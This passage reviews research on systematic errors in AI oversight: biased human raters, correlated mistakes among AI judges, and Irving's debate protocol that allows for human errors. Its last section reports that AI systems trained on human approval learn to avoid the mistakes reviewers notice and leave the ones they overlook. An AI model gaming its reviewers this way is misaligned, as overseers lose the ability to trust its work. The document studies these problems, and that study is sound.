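In the experiments, the error in the learned reward function did shrink steadily as the model of the human improved. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance, cared too much about immediate rewards or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner several models of the players, each mixing this program with near-perfect play in a different proportion. The learner came closer to the true reward function as the imitation program's share of the model increased.

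These results are encouraging, but the researchers could improve the model only because they already had a copy of the players' behaviour and knew where the players were supposed to land. A learner without that knowledge would have to work out the bias and the goal together. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Shah and others, who found it difficult to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks without prior knowledge. They also cite a more hopeful 2021 paper by Chan and others, who found that a learner can sometimes infer the reward function better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows what kind of irrationality the person has.

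### Consistent bias in human ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people rate chatbot replies, and one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful requests are from 0 to 100. One of them scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, and the same request in different words at 0.

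If such inconsistency were random, removing the least consistent people would make the average more precise without moving it much. To test this on PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

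The researchers take this to mean that unstable judgments make the results more lenient. But their measure also counts a person as inconsistent if they notice that one privacy request is harmless and another is dangerous. Someone who rates every privacy request 100 counts as perfectly consistent. The two groups clearly differ, but the data don't show which of them is biased.

The paper's main figure, 18.6% of requests, may also overstate the effect on majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and compared their verdicts with those of panels from the whole pool. Panels of consistent raters reversed 17 verdicts, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts. Keeping only the consistent raters would then change about 11% of the verdicts. The paper leaves open whether filtering raters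 this way would produce a better reward model.

Consistency checks also miss people who misread the question in the same way every time. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable, sincere answers to a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for groups that interpret a question differently, or interviewing raters about what they think it means. If everyone misreads it the same way, only the interviews have much chance of revealing the problem.

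Working conditions can create shared errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how a rater's state may change during the work and distort the labels, including cases where this happens to many raters together. For example, if everyone judges the longest texts at the end of a tiring session, the effect of tiredness will look like an opinion about long texts.

A bias that nearly everyone shares would mislead Huang and colleagues' method, just as a coordinated majority of malicious labelers can. Statistical methods can separate the effects of difficult questions from those of unusual raters, but only under assumptions about how these effects combine. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which describes its results as evidence rather than proof, recommends having more people rate the same items and repeating the ratings over time.

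### When AI judges agree

Developers increasingly use language models as labelers, and several 2026 papers measure how often these models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave 1,000 questions to nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, so no way of counting the votes could have produced the right answer to those. If the models' errors were independent, the chance of all nine being wrong on even one question would have been small.

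The paper summarises this with an effective number of votes. If the errors of *m* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation here was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Their shared errors persisted when the model family, instruction style or random seed changed, so using models from different companies may not remove them.

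Checking whether a judge agrees with itself is more useful, though limited. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the odds of an error were about eight times higher when a model's answers were inconsistent, so discarding inconsistent answers removes many mistakes. However, when a model was consistent but wrong, it always repeated the wrong answer after the options were reordered, and it did so 69% of the time after the question was paraphrased.

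Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study what to do when a label may be wrong because of a shared bias. The learner can ask another judge to check the label, ask for a new one, or send the question to a more reliable arbitrator at a higher cost. In their model, a check passes with probability σ(*s*) if the label is right and σ(−*s*) if it is wrong, where *s* measures how reliable the check is. A shared bias that favours the label adds a term inside the brackets.

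Suppose *s* = 1 and the bias adds 2. A correct label passes 73% of checks when there is no bias. A wrong label that the bias favours also passes 73%, because −1 + 2 = 1. If 73 of 100 checks pass, a learner that assumes independent errors will put the odds that the label is right at about 10²⁰ to 1, even though this result is equally likely if the label is wrong and the bias favours it.

A fresh label can help reveal a shared mistake if the bias affects it less than it affected the old label. If *s* = 2 for a fresh label and the bias adds 1, the new label agrees with the old one 88% of the time when the old label is right and 27% when it is wrong. If the bias added 4, the new label would agree 88% of the time in both cases, so asking for it would be pointless.

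In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this method lowered the combined penalty for errors and checking by about 5% on average, compared with a method that estimated the chance of an error and the chance of a bias separately. But this method is optimal only if the learner knows how strongly the bias affects each kind of question, which a learner facing an unknown shared bias does not know.

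A small number of human labels can help correct a mistake that every labeler makes. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 AI judges that all departed from human preferences in the same direction. With 100 or 400 human labels, the learner could usually correct for this. It could do so even when the judges' preferences were the exact opposite of people's, because it could reverse their answers. The correction worked less well when the judges were near-copies of each other and judged something largely unrelated to human preferences. In the worst of these cases, with 400 human labels, the error was about twice as high as with judges that were unrelated to each other. The simulation treats the human labels as the standard, so a bias shared by the human labelers would remain.

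### A debate that allows for human errors

In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim that could be broken down into a huge tree of smaller questions. To save the human judge from working through the whole tree, the debaters focus on the branch where they disagree, and the human answers only a question at the end of it. Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that debate can be safe only if answering every question in the tree would give a safe result. If humans make consistent errors, this condition can fail before anyone trains a debater.

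Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, therefore assumes that humans are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. It may mark at most a share ε of all questions.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

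If a false claim depends on human errors, Bob can mark exactly the questions that humans get wrong and put in the right answers. If the claim is true, a dishonest Bob can replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that still works whichever share ε of the answers he changes. Irving states that Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists, provided both debaters have unlimited computing power. He is less sure what happens when their computing power is realistically limited.

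If Alice's claim depends on a single question, Bob can mark that question and win. Now suppose her claim depends on the majority of answers to 1,000 random questions, and 600 of the human's answers support her. With ε = 5%, Bob can change about 50 of them, which leaves her with 550. But the human may already have been wrong on another 50 questions that should have supported her. Relative to the true answers, her argument may therefore have to withstand errors on 2ε of the questions.

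Bob's rule has to cover every question that could come up, so it is far too long to write down. Irving suggests storing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument starts. Whenever a question comes up, someone asks Cliff whether to mark it and then resets Cliff to the stored state, so earlier questions can't influence the answer. Random test questions show whether Cliff marks too many. Irving notes that Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

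### Which questions the share refers to

People who answer 99% of everyday questions correctly may do much worse in a debate. If there are a million questions and people get 10,000 of them wrong, debaters who need answers to only 100 questions can choose all 100 from those 10,000. They can learn to do this without intending to, because training rewards whatever wins.

Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions trained debaters ask. If ε refers to everyday questions, Bob may be able to change every answer in the debate, since 100 unusual questions are a small part of the million. That protects against human errors, but it can stop Alice from winning with a true claim. If ε refers to the debaters' own questions, Bob can change only a few answers, so people must be right on nearly all of these unusual questions. Their record on everyday questions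 is poor evidence that they will be. Developers can at least record which questions the trained debaters ask.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai gave an example of how bad the problem could be when ε refers to all possible questions. In his example, the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny share of all programs are relevant to it, so Bob can change every relevant answer. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai was unsure how well the analogy fits and asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the claim. Bob does in the version with Cliff, because the question comes first.

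Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε when many important questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving teams of experts more time, then compare these with the ordinary answers to estimate the error rate, and that they would also have to know which questions to test. The comparison would miss any mistake that the experts share with everyone else.

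Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop being useful for the task and then lower it slightly. This gives as much protection as the task allows, but the resulting ε depends on how much interference the arguments can withstand, not on how often people are wrong. If people err on 5% of the questions and the debates stop working at 2%, ε will end up below 2%. He said that this option "isn't amazing".

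### Errors that training makes harder to find

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how AI systems that do safety research and learn from human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. The mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers overlook, so an estimate of the reviewers' error rate made before training may be too low afterwards.

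Shared errors also make combined results less reliable. Suppose ten research papers each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption and go wrong together when it is false, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be common, because AI researchers may share training data and even weights, and their human reviewers share biases too.

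Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods don't handle this well. Those methods usually break a claim into steps that imply the conclusion if each is correct, but a judgment about safety has to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. They propose testing new methods on problems that experts can judge but other people tend to get wrong. Because the researchers would know the right answers, they could measure whether a method helps non-experts find them.
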